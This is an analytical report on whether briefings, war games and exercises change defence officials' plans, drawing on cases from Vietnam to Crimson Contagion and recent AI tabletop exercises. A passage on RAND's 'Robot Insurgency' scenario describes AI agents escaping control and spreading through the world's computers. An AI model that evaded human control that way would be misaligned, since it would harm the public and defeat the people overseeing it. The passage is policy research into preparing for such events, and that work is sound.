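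*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) reports another survey at the two war colleges, which asked officers how much they trusted various uses of AI and how much they supported them. Lushenko's most troubling finding is that officers supported battlefield AI more than they trusted it when machines, rather than humans, oversaw it. He suspects that officers feel obliged to support systems that their leaders describe as essential for defeating a major rival. If he is right, teaching officers about the risks of AI may not change what they approve, because they already approve systems they have doubts about.

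A more innocent explanation is that officers may support weapons they don't trust because the alternatives are worse. Trust in this survey meant believing that a system would perform reliably, and an officer might reasonably support an autonomous drone that often fails if sending a pilot would be more dangerous. To tell these explanations apart, Lushenko would have to ask officers what they would approve if their superiors had no preference.

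None of these surveys of trust in AI asked officers how likely a system was to cause an accident, or how much they would spend to prevent one. None covered leaks from biological laboratories. A low trust rating could reflect fear of accidents, hacking, losing a job or taking the blame. The surveys therefore show that many officers have reservations about AI, but not whether they misjudge its accident risks.

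### Does evidence change what officials do?

All of these studies measured answers on a screen. The best-known test of whether evidence changes government policy took place outside defence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn research results, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to start sending such letters.

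For every ten mayors informed, one more town adopted a new policy, which is a large effect for a briefing. Ignorance can therefore be an obstacle even when officials have an obvious interest in the answer. If defence officials neglect accidents out of ignorance, informing them should help.

But a reminder letter is unusually easy to adopt because it costs little, brings in money within months, and had already been shown to work in trials. An accident precaution may cost a great deal, and its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Its advocates usually have to rely on engineering arguments and near misses, because no government can leave safety switches off half of its nuclear weapons to test whether the switches prevent accidents.

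A mayor can also do much more alone than most defence officials can. Suppose four offices must approve a precaution, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. All four approve about 6 per cent of the time. If a briefing raises each office's chance to 60 per cent, an effect as large as the one in Brazil, all four approve about 13 per cent of the time. That doubles the chance of success, but the precaution still fails about seven times out of eight. Sandia's engineers had a similar experience when they briefed well over a thousand outsiders about old nuclear weapons and waited years for changes.

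The same experiment would be difficult to run in a defence ministry. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of projects that adopt a precaution, researchers would need about 350 projects in each of two groups, or 700 in total. The Pentagon has counted only 378 AI projects. Many of their managers probably talk to one another, so information given to one group would soon reach the other. Secrecy might also prevent outsiders from checking what the managers did.

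The Brazilian result is most likely to carry over to precautions that are as easy to adopt as reminder letters. A commander who learns that automatically checking targets against public maps can catch outdated ones might be able to order that check without a new law or a large budget. Researchers could brief war college students, a group Friedman also studied, on the check and find out a year later whether those who had returned to command had used it.

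## Workshops, war games and briefings: what changed afterwards

No defence ministry seems to have published a trial like the one with Brazilian mayors, so the only way to judge whether workshops, war games and speeches work is to look at what happened afterwards. An official might leave a workshop on software accidents more worried, sign a directive on the subject, and still spend the same money on the same things. Attention, belief, written policy, and changed plans or budgets are separate outcomes, and evidence of one is only weak evidence of the next.

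### The grants for Danzig's outreach

In August 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $260,000 to CNAS so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy broadly agreed with his concerns and suggestions, and thought his experience made him particularly well suited to present them to the national security community. In 2018 it added $400,352, which it said was for Danzig to keep talking to American officials and also reach national security leaders abroad.

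Danzig was a sensible choice of messenger, since officers had listened more readily to a former fighter pilot during the campaign to fix old nuclear weapons. But he had already drafted the manuscript when the first grant arrived, so he would probably have published something like *Technology Roulette* without it. The money is more likely to have made a difference through the workshop and the speeches.

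CNAS launched the report on 4 June 2018 with a panel that included James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Valerie Browning, who ran a research office at DARPA; and Jeff Alstott, a programme manager at IARPA. Their presence is good evidence that people in the national security establishment were paying attention to the subject, but poor evidence that the report persuaded them, because people who agree to launch a report on losing control of technology are probably already interested in it. DARPA, for example, had started its programme on explaining AI decisions the year before.

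Danzig's ideas also appeared in discussions of official policy. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts advising the Pentagon, proposed the AI principles that the Pentagon adopted four months later. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* uses Danzig's image of technological roulette to explain the board's main worry, that an AI weapon might attack targets nobody had approved. The board's "governable" principle is close to Danzig's advice to build in off switches.

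This resemblance does not show that Danzig influenced the principles. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* traces the work to a Pentagon request and describes a year of consultation, with two public listening sessions, two practical exercises with defence leaders and staff, and 13 working group meetings. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had dealt with unintended attacks since 2012. Many others were making arguments similar to Danzig's, and the board would very likely have written something about unintended behaviour without him.

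His more demanding advice was that the United States make joint contingency plans with its opponents for accidents such as an escaped pathogen. Fewer people were giving this advice, so it is a better test of his influence. Washington has announced no such plan with China or Russia since his report appeared.

Open Philanthropy's public descriptions of the two grants contain no evaluation, and they do not identify the offices that heard Danzig speak or anything those offices did next. The renewal suggests that the foundation was satisfied with the first year's work, but a good report and well-attended talks could have satisfied it even if no office changed its practices.

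The two grants came to $660,352. If a serious accident would do $20 billion of harm, the outreach was worth its cost as long as it lowered the probability of such an accident by at least about 1 in 30,000. This is a reasonable defence of the spending, but a reduction that small would be far too small to detect in the accident record, so the record could never be used to judge whether the money was well spent.

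### Vietnam, 1964

The aftermath of some war games is better documented than that of Danzig's speeches. During the 1960s the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of games called Sigma to explore the conflict in Vietnam. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The games suggested that the United States might need as many as 500,000 troops and would face strong opposition at home.

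The best-known game, SIGMA II-64, took place in September 1964. Kempster's (1985) *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* describes a game from late that summer, based on an account by Robert Johnson, a former State Department official. Officials wanted to test whether bombing North Vietnam would make its government give up. A team under General Earle Wheeler played the North Vietnamese and responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the American team was still bombing and the situation in South Vietnam was worse than ever. A few months after the game, the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam.

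Lack of attention does not explain this. Walt Rostow, who had ordered the study that included the game, read its results and still became a leading supporter of a larger war. Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read them too. A historical panel that the Hoover Institution organised in 2024 started from the premise that there was little evidence of any influence on policy.

Part of the explanation is that the study offered officials no alternative. Its committee admitted that it could not suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory. At the 2024 panel, the historian Mark Moyar argued that President Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought losing South Vietnam would be much worse. If so, Johnson could have accepted the game's forecast and still escalated. Congress was in a better position when it worried about nuclear weapons in Europe, because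 engineers could show it a prototype lock.

Some officials may also have rejected evidence because of what it implied. Mai Elliott, who has written a history of RAND's work on the war, told the panel about a briefing for John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official. RAND's researchers had interviewed captured Viet Cong fighters and found them highly motivated. McNaughton replied that if this was true, "we are fighting on the wrong side of this war". By Elliott's account, he could not believe the findings.

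Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs Hoover's programme on war games, called Sigma a puzzle because it had everything a game should need in order to matter. But she warned against judging games by whether they predict the future. If officials play dozens of games with different outcomes, some will match events by luck, and historians will remember those. A game can be useful because it reveals a mistaken assumption, even if the crisis it simulates never happens.

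### Proud Prophet, 1983

Proud Prophet involved senior leaders much more directly. Several hundred officials and officers took part in this secret game, which began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for 12 days. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the most important American decisions themselves. They played through stand-ins because Weinberger feared that players would behave differently if they knew the two men were involved, or that someone would tell the press.

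The game started with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO's team followed the alliance's real 1967 doctrine, which called for conventional defence first, then limited use of nuclear weapons, then a general nuclear strike. The doctrine assumed the Soviet Union would stop after the limited strikes, but the team playing it kept fighting. Both teams used a hotline to explain themselves, and neither believed the other. The simulated war killed about half a billion people. Neither side had wanted it, and it emerged from two plans that each looked rational.

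Paul Bracken, who chronicled the Proud Prophet war game, writes that Weinberger and Vessey immediately abandoned several strategic ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. If he is right, the game changed the beliefs of two of the most powerful people in the Pentagon within two weeks.

The evidence for this is thin. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an Army War College article by Frank Jones, explains that the Pentagon has released the official report on the game only with heavy redactions covering its findings and their real-world implications. Most of the public account comes from Bracken and from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, and participants may overrate an event that impressed them. NATO did not formally replace the 1967 strategy until 1991, after the Cold War ended. Leaders may have changed classified war plans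 much earlier, but they also had reasons other than the game. In October 1983, for example, President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

### Eligible Receiver, 1997

The strongest evidence that an exercise changed an organisation comes from computer security. In June 1997 a National Security Agency team attacked the Pentagon's networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, playing hackers from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The team used ordinary equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet. According to *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), it broke into military networks and seriously disrupted the systems commanders use to give orders. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said the attackers had the defenders on the run by the third day and had used only about 30 per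 cent of what they could have.

The exercise showed that nobody had clear authority over the whole department's response, and that officers could not tell whether to treat an intrusion as a crime or an attack. The same problem appeared early in 1998, when real intruders, later found to be teenagers, broke into military computers in an episode the Pentagon called Solar Sunrise. In August the Joint Chiefs decided to create a joint task force to take charge of network defence, and the Secretary of Defense signed its charter on 4 December. After several reorganisations, the task force became part of Cyber Command.

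Accounts differ on how much credit the exercise deserves. Martelle writes that it led directly to the new task force, whose first commander told reporters in 1999 that his unit had grown out of it (Route Fifty, *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic*). But in an Air Force note from the period, *Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force*, Healey gives both the exercise and the real intrusion as reasons. The Joint Chiefs acted 14 months after the exercise and about six months after the intrusion.

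Suppose, to use invented figures, that the intrusion alone would have given the Pentagon a 70 per cent chance of creating a similar task force within two years, and that the exercise raised the chance to 90 per cent. The exercise would then deserve credit for adding 20 percentage points to the chance, not for all of Cyber Command. It might also have made the task force better or faster, because leaders already knew what was missing when the real intruders arrived.

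The change had practical effects. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) recounts that the Navy objected to the task force taking automatic authority over Navy systems in an emergency, and to a draft charter that gave Air Force officers both of the top posts. Services seldom fight over a reform unless they stand to lose something by it. The task force's duties also included directing action to stop an attack and limit the damage. Its planners specified that it would not take offensive action, according to the National Security Archive's *JTF Computer Network Defense*.

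Eligible Receiver is less encouraging for anyone who wants officials to plan for accidents. The exercise concerned hostile states, and the Pentagon responded with a familiar remedy, a military organisation. A similar exercise about a faulty software update would have had no enemy, so it might have interested senior officers far less.

### Smallpox and influenza

In June 2001, several American research institutes ran Dark Winter, an exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. Former senior officials played the members of the National Security Council, with Sam Nunn as president. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine and quickly ran short. Within two years the government had bought enough vaccine for every American.

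The government had already ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000, before the Dark Winter exercise took place. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, which killed five people, would probably have led to a much larger order even without the exercise. Dark Winter may have helped officials choose smallpox, out of many possible dangers, as the next one to prepare for.

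The vaccine policy that followed had mixed results, which shows that making officials more worried about a danger does not ensure that they will respond well to it. *Plagues, Public Health, and Politics*, an article by infectious disease specialists, praises the faster production of vaccine as prudent, but it criticises the government's later plan to vaccinate hundreds of thousands of healthcare workers and millions of emergency workers. The science behind the plan looked weak, the vaccine had known risks, and many of the workers declined it.

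Crimson Contagion, in August 2019, had a scenario much closer to the pandemic that followed. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) imagined a new influenza virus spreading around the world. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House's National Security Council took part. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) records that the department had no way to assign tasks to the rest of the government, would need more than $10 billion immediately, and could not rely on American factories for masks, syringes or vaccines.

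HHS finished the report in January 2020, and doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 on 21 January. That left too little time for the largest fixes, such as building a domestic mask industry, but officials could have acted on the findings once the virus appeared. The majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that the White House waited until late February to ask Congress for extra money. The government signed its first large contracts for protective equipment on 21 March, and deliveries began in May.

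Officials also learned little new from the exercise. The national stockpile held 12.5 million N95 respirators, many of them out of date, which was less than 1 per cent of the 1.7 to 3.5 billion that an earlier official estimate said a pandemic would require. More than ten recommendations from auditors and earlier reviews, some dating from 2007, were still outstanding. Democratic staff wrote the report and blamed a Republican administration for much of the response, but both parties share responsibility for these older failures. Think Global Health's *Coronavirus twenty year failure* likewise blames two decades of neglect.

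An earlier exercise, Clade X in 2018, had also found the country unprepared. According to a National Academies summary, a speaker named Khan said that officials had never taken the preparedness plans seriously. In the case of Crimson Contagion, therefore, officials had information but lacked money, clear authority or the will to obtain them. This fits the capacity and cost versions of the claim better than the misjudgement version.

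Some participants learned from the exercise. In *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, a podcast by the research organisation CNA, two officials who worked on the state's response discuss how lessons from the exercise shaped it. A state health department can rewrite its procedures in a few months and doesn't need $10 billion from Congress to do so. Only 12 states took part, so researchers could in principle compare their early responses with those of the other 38. However, the states that joined may have been better prepared from the start.

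### Officials and imaginary AI crises

Since 2024, researchers have held many similar exercises about AI. RAND has run the largest public series. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported in October 2025 that the team had held 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. They totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first published report, describes a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company says it has already succeeded.

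A scenario called Robot Insurgency deals directly with loss of control. Players act as the president's senior advisers during a huge cyberattack that nobody can trace. A week later in game time, they learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control are causing it and spreading through the world's computers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four sessions with different players.

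The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI for the attack. Retaliating against China for an accident could start a war, so the players wanted a way to trace an attack quickly. They also wanted backup communications and a detailed plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario described.

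RAND has also run exercises about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the ten exercises, which involved 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance, which would be equally useful after an accident or an attack. But the scenario also included governments and other groups racing to acquire similar weapons, so the players never had to plan for an accident alone.

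Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, and reported the results in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and the players had to decide whether to act against the company behind it, which their own state had funded. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on the company's account of its risks. They also spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. In Canada, a think tank and the government office that supports the prime minister and cabinet held a full-day exercise in spring 2025, described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

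These exercises reached a fair number of officials, but their designers did not set out to measure whether playing changed anyone's mind. RAND's stated questions were what issues the players tried to understand, what capabilities they wanted and what plans they thought somebody should write. The answers are useful to planners, but they do not show whether players who asked for a response plan had wanted one before the game, or asked for one again at work afterwards.

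### Working groups and defence acts

Some funders tried to influence governments through agreements between rivals. Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $101,187 over 18 months for a working group of technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to investigate confidence-building measures for military AI. These are steps that states take to prevent miscalculation and conflict. A familiar nuclear example is telling a rival about a missile test in advance so that nobody mistakes it for an attack.

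These measures are less demanding for governments than arms control, because nobody has to give up a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that it may be too early for limits on military AI, partly because nobody could check compliance. Under a 1987 nuclear treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring its neutrons, but no comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do. Fujimoto and Benz therefore point to a 2020 proposal by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and his colleagues for confidence-building measures between the leading AI countries.

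Some of these ideas later reached government, but perhaps not through the working group. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022 and ran the office that led the revision of its directive on autonomous weapons. The revised directive came out in January 2023, and the United States launched its declaration on responsible military AI the following month. An adviser who joins the government can put ideas directly into a draft, which a visiting speaker cannot. Neither Russia nor China has endorsed the declaration, so it did not achieve the agreement between rivals that the working group was meant to explore.

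Advocates have also worked through Congress. The defence act for 2025 states as policy that the use of AI should not compromise human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Encode, an advocacy group, reports that it helped develop the provision, worked with both armed services committees and led a coalition that included former defence officials and AI safety researchers. Its allies in Congress included Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs. An Encode officer points out in the group's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that no law had previously governed AI in nuclear weapons systems.

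Encode is describing its own success, and the policy was not new. The Biden administration had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on much the same principle in November 2024, a month before the act became law. The advocates gained a more durable commitment, since a new president can drop a predecessor's policy more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But a statement of policy comes with no money, inspector or deadline. The model assessment team that Congress ordered a year later has more practical force because it has deadlines.

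### How far the evidence reaches

| Effort | Attention | Belief | Written policy | Plans or budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig's outreach | Yes | Unknown | Similar ideas in the AI principles, cause unclear | No public evidence |
| Vietnam game, 1964 | Yes | Little sign of change | None | None |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Yes | Yes, according to participants | NATO's strategy stayed in force | Unclear, because records are secret |
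| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | Yes | Yes, judging by leaders' actions | Task force charter | New task force, after a real intrusion |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Yes | Unknown | Vaccination plan, cause unclear | More vaccine, after real attacks |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Yes | Mostly confirmed known gaps | None in time | Some changes in New Mexico |
| AI exercises, 2025–26 | Yes | Unknown | No public evidence | No public evidence |
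| Group on confidence-building measures | Some | Unknown | Similar ideas in the 2023 declaration, cause unclear | No public evidence |
| Advocacy on nuclear AI | Yes | Unknown | Defence act for 2025 | None required |

Almost every workshop, war game and briefing got attention, which organisers can attract with a good speaker and an interesting scenario. The evidence that these events changed participants' beliefs is much weaker and comes mainly from participants' memories. Friedman's randomised trial of a two-minute briefing is better evidence that officials can change their judgements.

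The largest changes in plans and budgets followed Eligible Receiver and Dark Winter, and in both cases a real attack came within a year. Exercises may work mainly by preparing officials to make changes during the next emergency. COVID-19 shows that this helps only if officials can make the changes quickly. A country without mask factories could not build them in the months it took the Joint Chiefs to create a task force.

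Both exercises also concerned deliberate attacks. None of the nine efforts provides public evidence that an exercise or speech, without a real incident, led a defence ministry to spend more on preventing its own accidents. This is only limited evidence of failure, because such changes are often classified and several of the AI exercises are recent.

### The critics' case

A designer's assumptions can determine the result of an exercise in advance, sometimes unintentionally. Dark Winter began with about 3,000 infected people and assumed that each would infect ten others. At that rate, the third round of further infections would produce 3 million new cases. If each person had infected three others, that round would have produced 81,000. Officials would probably have bought very different amounts of vaccine depending on which figure they saw.

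*Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, a research paper from the same year, shows how much depends on such choices. With a transmission rate of five and a late response, an average of 43 million doses would be needed, and a cautious planner would have wanted 140 million. The paper also warns that such a large stockpile could leave too little money for quarantine and public education, and could tempt officials to vaccinate everyone because they had the doses.

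RAND's exercises have a milder version of the same problem. In Robot Insurgency, the organisers told the players that rogue AI was to blame, then asked what the country lacked, so the players could not conclude that rogue AI was too unlikely to prepare for. An exercise can reasonably assume a disaster in order to find gaps in preparation, as a fire drill does, but the players' alarm is not evidence that the disaster is likely.

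Armed forces can also skew exercises. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general playing the enemy sank much of the fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. Independent sponsors may be more willing to accept an embarrassing result, although they also prefer some conclusions to others.

Another objection is that outsiders may misjudge what the government already does. Players in Robot Insurgency thought that the United States had not built the means to find and shut down infected machines. They might be right, but there could be a classified plan that they had never seen or could not mention. Danzig is less open to this criticism than most because he once ran the Navy. Including officials as players also helps, but an official from one agency may know little about another's secret programmes.

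Funders' interests also deserve scrutiny. Open Philanthropy chose Danzig mainly because it agreed with him, so it was paying to spread a message rather than test it. Smith and colleagues list the same foundation as a donor for Robot Insurgency, along with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, whose business could gain or lose from new rules on AI. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings, but a donor can still shape a debate by deciding whether a subject gets 52 exercises or none.

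Hackcurio's *They now know that the horse is out of the barn* criticises Eligible Receiver more broadly, arguing that American policy on computer security has since followed the concerns of secretive agencies, to the detriment of ordinary users. Persuading defence officials to care about AI accidents could have a similar side effect if they then took over a problem that civilian regulators would handle better.

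### How to measure changed plans

The simplest way to evaluate an event is to ask people the same questions before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an evaluation of this kind at Harvard University, where the audience heard a 13-minute talk by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and a discussion of about 35 minutes. Researchers asked the audience four questions beforehand, including how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Afterwards they repeated all four and added one about how much each person had already heard of such arguments. Anyone who holds a workshop for officials could do this at almost no cost.

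Surveying people before and after a talk would measure their stated beliefs, and only if the organisers were careful. Suppose 100 people give an average probability of 20 per cent before the talk, and 40 of them, whose average was 5 per cent, leave early. The other 60 averaged 30 per cent from the start, so the second survey would show a rise of ten percentage points even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing each person's two answers solves this problem, but people may still give the answer they think the speaker wants.

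To measure whether workshops change plans, a funder could offer one to every office that uses AI decision-support systems and choose each office's subject at random. Some offices would learn how to catch outdated entries in their databases, and the others would learn how to recover from a faulty software update. Inspectors would later check every office for both precautions, without knowing which workshop it had attended. If the workshops worked, each group would do better than the other on the subject it was taught. Random assignment would spread the keen offices across both groups, so they would not distort the comparison.

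The inspectors should count only steps that require effort from an office, such as budgeting money, giving a named person time for the work, or rehearsing the new procedure with staff. With 62 offices in each group, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 30 per cent in the share of offices that had adopted a precaution. That is a large effect, but a workshop with a much smaller effect may not justify the officials' time.

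Secrecy would make this harder but not impossible. Inspectors with security clearances could examine the plans and publish only how many offices in each group had changed them. They would have to wait at least two years, because the Pentagon starts preparing each budget about two years before it spends the money.
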